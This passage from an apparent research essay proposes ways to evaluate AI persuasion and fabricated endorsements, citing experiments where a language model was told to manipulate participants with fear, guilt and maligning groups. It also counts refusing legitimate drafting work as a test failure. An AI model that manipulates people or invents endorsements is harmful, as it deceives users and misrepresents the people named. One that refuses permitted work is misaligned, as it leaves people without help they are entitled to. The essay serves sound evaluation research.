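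Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and could back it with their own money. They could donate some of a $3 bonus to a campaign group, stake an extra dollar on the investments they had chosen, or give up part of their bonus for a trial of a food supplement. The table shows how many of those who began on the side opposite the promoted one switched, and how many people committed money. The percentages are calculated from the published counts.

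| Outcome | Cards | AI given only the goal | AI told to manipulate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: changed sides | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Finance: staked the extra bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Health: changed sides | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Health: paid for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

In the policy experiments, 30.3% of the model's responses contained a manipulative technique when it was told to manipulate, compared with 8.8% when it was given only the goal. Yet it changed only about 3 more minds in every 100 when told to manipulate, with a 95% interval of roughly −3 to 10. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that propensity, meaning how often a model manipulates, does not reliably predict efficacy. But the interval leaves room for a modest effect, and in the health experiments the model did much better when told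 to manipulate. The researchers measured propensity only in the policy experiments, so it is unclear whether more frequent manipulation explains the health result.

People were less likely to change their minds in conversations where the model appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned a group or cast doubt on other sources of information. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to guilt because people were already resisting.

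An evaluation should measure behaviour as well as opinions, because the two can change by different amounts. Compared with the cards, the policy chatbots won over at least 14 more of every 100 opponents, but only 2.6 more of every 100 participants donated (interval 0.2 to 4.9, with the two AI groups combined). On policy and health, Indian participants were less likely than British and American participants to become more convinced of a view they already held, but more likely to commit money.

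### The missing endorser

None of the nine experiments tested a named endorser. The experiments used only text, and Akbulut and colleagues note that they studied the model as a manipulator, not as a tool for producing deceptive content for someone else's campaign. Their list of eight manipulative techniques includes false promises and pressure to conform, but not false claims about who supports something. Because the non-explicit instructions ruled out invented misinformation, the experiments can't show whether a model with a persuasive goal would invent an endorsement unprompted.

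The closest thing to a fake endorsement was in the comparison group, where the health cards quoted invented reviews from a supposed focus group. In one, a user reported falling asleep within 15 minutes of taking a tablet. After reading these cards, 46% of people changed sides, compared with 31% for the policy cards, which claimed to summarise search results. The researchers suggest that the reviews may have appealed to people more, but people also hold firmer views about facial recognition than about sleeping tablets, so the comparison is loose. The invented reviews were at least as persuasive as a chatbot instructed not to deceive.

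### Why ratings of persuasiveness are poor evidence

People are poor judges of how persuasive an endorsement is, as the Pew poll about Oprah Winfrey's endorsement suggested. Showing them a fake endorsement and asking how persuasive it seems would therefore be unreliable, though it would cost less.

In the Google DeepMind experiments, participants' ratings of the chatbots were also an unreliable guide to how far the chatbots moved them. Participants rated the policy chatbots as more knowledgeable and helpful than the finance chatbots, although the finance chatbots moved people much further relative to the cards. The ratings did match the effects for the health chatbots, which came last in both ratings and persuasion. But people cannot report an influence they haven't noticed. Participants gave the policy chatbots 3.5 to 3.7 out of 5 for being balanced and objective, although every one of them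 was secretly arguing for one side.

Ratings of endorsements also don't show backlash. A Democrat might well have rated Donald Trump's vaccine endorsement as persuasive, thinking of its effect on Republicans, while becoming less willing to get vaccinated themselves. Ratings from another AI model would be cheaper still, but they would need to be checked against changes in real people's opinions, and anyone with that data would no longer need the ratings.

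### Persuasion in developers' safety frameworks

Large AI developers publish safety frameworks, which set out the dangers they test for and the level at which they would add safeguards. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) includes a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this threshold if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, and severe harm could reasonably result. Google labels the threshold exploratory because research on the subject is at an early stage. This version of the framework, 3.1, came out in April and was still the newest in late September, according to Rijo's *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (2026).

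The threshold covers changes that happen "over the course of interactions with the model". Someone who watches a fake video on social media never interacts with the model that made it, so a model could apparently produce very persuasive synthetic endorsements without reaching the threshold. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, the framework also focuses on harmful outcomes, so frequent but unsuccessful manipulation would not count either. Google still tests for manipulation, and its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) has a section on it that includes testing by outsiders.

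xAI tests for it too. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses harmful manipulation alongside cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

OpenAI has moved in the other direction by dropping persuasion from the risks its framework tracks. An early version graded persuasion from low to critical, as it did cybersecurity, but the three kinds of capability tracked in the *Preparedness Framework* (2025) do not include it. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that the company now deals with persuasion through its rules for model behaviour, restrictions on using its products for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations into misuse. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that OpenAI seemed to have stopped treating persuasion as a core risk. The framework may change again. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules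 after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting it in August 2026 after a model came close to the framework's critical threshold for cyberattacks.

Rules on how AI tools are used suit synthetic endorsements fairly well, since the same voice-cloning tool can help a forger or a singer who has lost her voice. But a ban on campaigning doesn't show how often a model breaks it or how much harm results. Three kinds of test could help measure both.

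### Testing how often a model fabricates endorsements

Evaluators can test a model's behaviour without human participants. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, is a useful precedent because it measures how often models attempt persuasion, whether or not they succeed. In its tests, several leading models from August 2025 tried to persuade people of controversial claims and conspiracy theories almost every time, and somewhat less often when the topic was plainly harmful. Newer GPT and Claude models had improved while Gemini had got worse, so developers would need to repeat such a test for each release.

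For endorsements, the testers would vary what they ask for:

| What the tester gives the model | What would count as a failure |
| --- | --- |
| A request for a statement of support from a named person | The model writes it as if it were real |
| Only a goal, such as persuading readers to back a ballot measure | The model invents a supporter |
| A goal and a list of genuine supporters | The model adds names or exaggerates what the supporters said |
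| A request for a draft that the named person will approve | The model refuses legitimate work |

Without the last row, a model could get a perfect score by refusing everything. Press officers often draft quotations for other people to approve, and a useful model should be able to help them.

The testers would repeat each request with different endorsers, media and languages. A filter that recognises Taylor Swift's face may not recognise a county sheriff's, and safeguards that work in English may be weaker in Swahili. The testers should test the whole product, because a company may block a fake video with a filter outside the model. Four requests, five types of endorser, four media and five languages would give 400 combinations, and running 50 scenarios for each would produce 20,000 outputs. A quarter of these would be videos, which would cost $15,000 at $3 each.

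Evaluators can find it hard to tell whether a model has fabricated an endorsement or recalled a real one. An invented ballot measure avoids this problem because nobody can have endorsed it. But the model might treat an invented measure as fiction and be less careful, so about half the scenarios should concern real measures, with a verified list of who supports them.

A low failure rate means different things for direct requests for a fake and for tasks that give the model only a persuasive goal. If a model complies with only 1% of direct requests, a forger who tries 100 times still has a 63% chance of success, assuming the attempts are independent (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). For direct requests, the chance of getting a usable fake within a fixed number of attempts, including rephrased requests, is therefore more informative than the rate per request. For persuasive tasks, the rate per task matters more,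 because most users aren't trying to deceive anyone and would ask only once. Even at a rate of 1 in 1,000, a million persuasive texts would include 1,000 with invented supporters.

Showing that a rate is low takes many trials. If a model invents no endorsements in *n* independent trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, the 95% upper confidence limit. That limit is 6% after 50 such trials and 0.1% after 3,000.

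The testers would probably use an AI model to judge so many outputs. Akbulut and colleagues did this for manipulative techniques, and their judge was right about 95% of clear cases but agreed with human reviewers on only 57% of difficult ones. A false claim of support should be easier to recognise than an appeal to guilt, but small error rates still matter when fabrication is rare. If 2% of outputs contain a fake endorsement, and the judge catches 94% of those but wrongly flags 3% of the rest, the measured rate will be 4.8%, and most of the flagged outputs will contain no fake endorsement. People should therefore check every flagged output and a random sample of the others.

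### A human trial with genuine and synthetic endorsers

The behavioural test can't show whether a fake endorsement persuades anyone. That requires a randomised trial that keeps the argument the same and varies only the endorser, the origin of the recording and the label.

One group would watch an unrelated video. Another would watch a short argument for a policy, read by an unnamed narrator. The remaining groups would hear the same words from an in-group politician, an out-group politician or an expert. Each of these recordings would be either genuine or synthetic, and would have either no label or a label that truthfully states how it was made. The three endorsers, two origins and two labelling conditions combine to make 12 groups, and the two groups without an endorser bring the total to 14.

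The researchers would need endorsers who support the policy, so that neither the real nor the synthetic version misrepresents their opinion. Each endorser would record the argument and then approve a synthetic version of themselves saying the same words. A Republican politician would be the in-group endorser for Republicans and the out-group endorser for Democrats, so a difference between the in-group and out-group conditions could not come from one politician being a better speaker. The experiment should include several endorsers of each type, because using only one doctor would mainly show how people respond to that doctor.

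The table defines the main comparisons, with invented averages on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Comparison | Calculation | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Message effect | Unnamed narrator − unrelated video | 54 − 50 = 4 |
| Endorser effect | Genuine, unlabelled − unnamed narrator | 57 − 54 = 3 |
| Forger's gain | Synthetic, unlabelled − unnamed narrator | 56 − 54 = 2 |
| Effect of imitation | Synthetic, unlabelled − genuine, unlabelled | 56 − 57 = −1 |
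| Effect of disclosure | Synthetic, labelled − synthetic, unlabelled | 54.5 − 56 = −1.5 |
| Gain left after disclosure | Synthetic, labelled − unnamed narrator | 54.5 − 54 = 0.5 |

The forger's gain is the most important of these because it measures how much persuasion a convincing fake adds to the argument alone. The researchers should estimate it separately for each type of endorser to reveal any backlash against the out-group politician. Another group that sees the endorser without the argument would help settle whether endorsers add to the effect of arguments or replace it.

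Researchers should ask whether participants thought the recording was real only after measuring their opinions, because the question makes people suspicious. They should also give participants a chance to act, for example by donating part of a bonus, as in the Google DeepMind experiments.

Because the endorsers in this design must really support the policy, the trial can't include the surprising endorsements that may persuade people most. It also can't test a label saying that the person never endorsed the policy, since the label would be false.

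### How many participants the trial needs

The number of people needed in each group depends on the smallest effect worth detecting (δ) and the standard deviation of the ratings (σ). For an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% threshold, the formula is

*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² ÷ δ²

With a standard deviation of 25, detecting a difference of 2 points takes 2 × 7.84 × 625 ÷ 4 = 2,450 people per group.

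Measuring an interaction takes more people. For example, researchers may want to know whether a label weakens a synthetic expert's endorsement more than a synthetic politician's. They would estimate the label's effect for each endorser and subtract one from the other, which combines the noise from four groups instead of two. The 2 in the formula becomes a 4, so an interaction of 2 points takes 4,900 people in each of the four groups.

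| Difference to detect | People per group, simple comparison | People per cell, interaction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 points | 1,090 | 2,180 |
| 2 points | 2,450 | 4,900 |
| 1 point | 9,800 | 19,600 |

The 14 groups together would need 34,300 people for the simple comparisons and 68,600 for the interactions. Hackenburg and colleagues collected more responses than that in their experiments on AI persuasion. Chen and colleagues paid $2.39 for each chatbot conversation through Prolific. At that rate, the larger version would cost about $164,000, which a leading AI developer could easily afford.

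Researchers could use fewer participants if they also asked for their opinions a few weeks before the experiment. If the earlier answers have a correlation of 0.7 with the later ones, adjusting for them removes about half the variance, and 1,250 people per group would be enough to detect an effect of 2 points. Testing the forger's gain for three types of endorser would require more people, because the standard correction for three tests raises the number per group from 2,450 to about 3,270.

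The trial should also include a yes-or-no question, because the cost formula uses the number of supporters, and a 2-point rise in the average rating is not the same as 2 more supporters in every 100. When opinion is evenly divided, the answers to this question have a standard deviation of about 50 points, so detecting a 2-point change takes 9,800 people per group.

### A field test with consenting endorsers

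Even a very large survey experiment can't measure how many people would see an endorsement in ordinary life, because its participants have to watch the recording. A field test would measure that, as well as how much smaller the endorsement's effect is outside a survey.

The researchers would again work with people who really hold the view they endorse, and would choose a cause that few people object to, such as getting a flu vaccination or testing smoke alarms. They would buy advertising space and randomly show people the endorser's message, the same message from an unnamed narrator or an unrelated advertisement. They would record how long each person watched and, with permission, whether that person later booked a vaccination. In the same weeks, they would show the same videos to survey participants from the same towns. The field discount is then

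field discount = effect per person who saw the advertisement ÷ effect in the survey

If the endorser adds 3 points in the survey and 0.42 points among people who saw the advertisement, the discount is 0.42 ÷ 3 = 14%. The version with the unnamed narrator would show whether the discount for the argument differs from the discount for the endorser.

Detecting an effect of 0.42 percentage points would take about 222,000 viewers per group if half of people take the action anyway. If only one person in five sees the advertisement and the researchers can't tell which ones, they would need about 5.6 million people per group. The unrelated advertisement avoids that problem by identifying comparable people who would have seen the real one. Choosing a rarer action also reduces the number needed. If only 5% of people would otherwise book a vaccination, about 42,000 viewers per group would be enough to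 detect an effect of the same size, but the effect may well be smaller for a rare action.

Even a test of that size would give an interval of about 4% to 24% around a discount of 14%, without counting the uncertainty in the survey result. That is still much narrower than the experts' range of 1% to 60%.

The field test should use genuine endorsements or clearly labelled synthetic copies. Showing unlabelled deepfakes to people who never agreed to be in a study would be hard to justify, and in the European Union it could break the AI Act's disclosure rule. The researchers would therefore have to assume that a fake people believe loses as much of its effect in the field as a genuine endorsement does. This seems reasonable for attention, since people scroll past both in the same way, but a fake that spreads publicly may also prompt a denial, and the test can't measure the effect of that denial.

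### Consent and debriefing

Experiments on deception have to mislead people to some extent. In the Google DeepMind experiments, the campaign groups, investment funds and supplements were all fictional. An internal review board chaired by independent academics supervised the work. At the end, participants watched a video and read an explanation of what was fictional, then took a compulsory quiz to show they had understood it.

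Researchers running a trial of synthetic endorsements also need the consent of the people they imitate, who should approve each recording, know who will see it and be able to withdraw. This includes politicians, though researchers sometimes use their likenesses without asking on the grounds that they are public figures. A clip that leaks from a study can mislead voters as easily as one made by a forger. Because of that risk, nobody should run these trials on a real contest shortly before an election either.

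Telling participants in advance that they may see fakes would respect their choice more fully, but it would make them suspicious and reduce the effect being measured. A common compromise is to tell them that some details of the study will be explained only at the end, and to let them withdraw their data then.

Debriefing makes it hard to measure how long an effect lasts. Researchers can't ethically let people leave the study with a false belief about who supports a policy, so they tell participants that the endorsement was fake. A follow-up survey a month later then measures the effect of a thoroughly corrected fake, which will usually be smaller than that of an uncorrected one. Delaying the debriefing for a month would avoid this problem but leave thousands of people misinformed in the meantime.

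Working with endorsers who really hold the view removes most of this conflict. Participants who watched the genuine recording have nothing false to unlearn, so the researchers can survey them again after five weeks. Those who watched the synthetic copy were misled only about how it was made, and a review board might let the researchers wait to tell them. If it didn't, the researchers could assume that the synthetic copy's effect fades at the same rate as the genuine recording's.

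Researchers can also ask for participants' opinions again straight after the debriefing, to measure how much of the effect survives a correction that everybody has read. Real denials reach fewer people and explain less, so this result would be close to the best a denial could achieve. It would also show whether the debriefing had worked. Researchers should not assume that it had, because Clark and Lewandowsky found that deepfake confessions influenced people who had been warned about them.

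### Simulated participants

Researchers can avoid many of these ethical problems by having AI models play the participants. Akbulut and colleagues generated additional conversations this way, partly because they could then prompt the tested model to behave worse than would have been acceptable with real people. The table shows how often the tested model's responses contained a manipulative technique.

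| Conversation partner | Model given only the goal | Model told to manipulate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Real people | 8.8% | 30.3% |
| Simulated people | 22.3% | 64.5% |

The model used manipulative techniques more than twice as often with simulated people as with real users, probably because the simulated people behaved differently in conversation. An evaluation based only on simulations would have greatly overstated how often the model manipulates real users. However, the two conditions ranked in the same order with both groups, so simulations may be good enough for comparing models or for finding rare failures that people can then investigate.

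Simulated participants are much less suitable for measuring persuasion. The researchers told each one how much it knew about the subject and how strongly to resist, so any measured shift in its beliefs would partly reflect those instructions. A model asked to play a Trump supporter may also exaggerate real supporters' loyalty. Before relying on simulated participants, researchers would have to show that the simulations predict the results of new human trials, including backlash. Predicting the results of famous old experiments proves little, because those results may have been in the models' training data.

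### What a forger could do without the model

A model adds to the risk only if a forger's work would be harder without it. Google measures harm relative to a world without generative AI. When Google decides whether to release a model that has reached a threshold, it also considers what other public models can do.

The two baselines can give very different results. Compared with no generative AI, a new model might help a forger a lot with video and hardly at all with written quotations, which anyone can invent. Compared with the models already available, it might add almost nothing in either case. Evaluations should report both comparisons. The second is reasonable for a single release, but if every developer uses only that one, each can truthfully conclude that its own model adds little while the total risk keeps growing.

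Testers could measure the difference directly by giving several small teams the same budget, the same two days and the same consenting endorser. Some teams would use only ordinary editing software, others the best public models and others the new model. Each set of clips would then be shown to an extra group in the human trial, and the increase in the forger's gain would measure how much the new model helped. The testers should also count the usable clips each team made. In Dan's experiment, fake scandals did as much damage when made with simple editing as when made with AI, so a new model may increase the number of fakes far more than the effect of each one.

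Teams should work on closed systems, and researchers should publish the measurements without the clips or the methods that got past a model's safeguards.

### Results that should count as high risk

For elections and public health, a model should count as high risk if it meets three conditions. First, a moderately persistent user can get it to produce convincing fake endorsements attributed to real people without their permission. Second, those endorsements persuade clearly more people than the same argument with no name attached, and the difference is large enough to matter given how many people a forger could reach. Third, the forger could not do nearly as well without the model.

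How persuasive a fake must be to pose a high risk depends heavily on the field test. Suppose the forger's gain is 2 percentage points, one voter in five sees the fake and 14% of the effect survives. Support then rises by 2 × 0.2 × 0.14 = 0.056 points, or 560 people in an electorate of a million, which would decide only a very close contest. If three voters in five see the fake and 60% of the effect survives, support rises by 0.72 points, or 7,200 people. A shift of half a point, or 5,000 people per million, would be a sensible threshold for high risk, although any threshold is partly arbitrary.

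A trial that finds no effect does not by itself show that a model's risk is below the threshold. With 2,450 people per group and a standard deviation of 25 points, an estimate of exactly zero has a 95% confidence interval of −1.4 to 1.4 points. Developers should call the risk low only if the top of the trial's interval, combined with a high estimate of reach, is still below the threshold. If the interval includes the threshold, the trial was too small to show whether the risk is low.

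A model that invents endorsements when given only a persuasive goal needs fixing, even if the endorsements persuade no one. They misrepresent the people named, and the user may publish the text without realising it is false. For this behaviour, an evaluation only needs to measure how often the model invents endorsements, and a developer could reasonably delay a release if the rate were above 1 in 1,000.

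Fraud needs a different standard because a persuasion trial could never show that a model is safe. Suppose one viewer in 10,000 believes a fake celebrity endorsement and loses $6,000, roughly the average loss in the Tbilisi call centre case. A million views would cost about $50,000 in advertising and produce 100 victims, with total losses of $600,000. In a trial with 2,450 people per group, the expected number of victims would be only 0.2, so the trial would probably miss the harm. For investment offers and medical products, developers should therefore judge a model by how often it produces fake endorsements. They should treat easy access to convincing fake endorsements from real people as high risk, even if the average viewer isn't persuaded.
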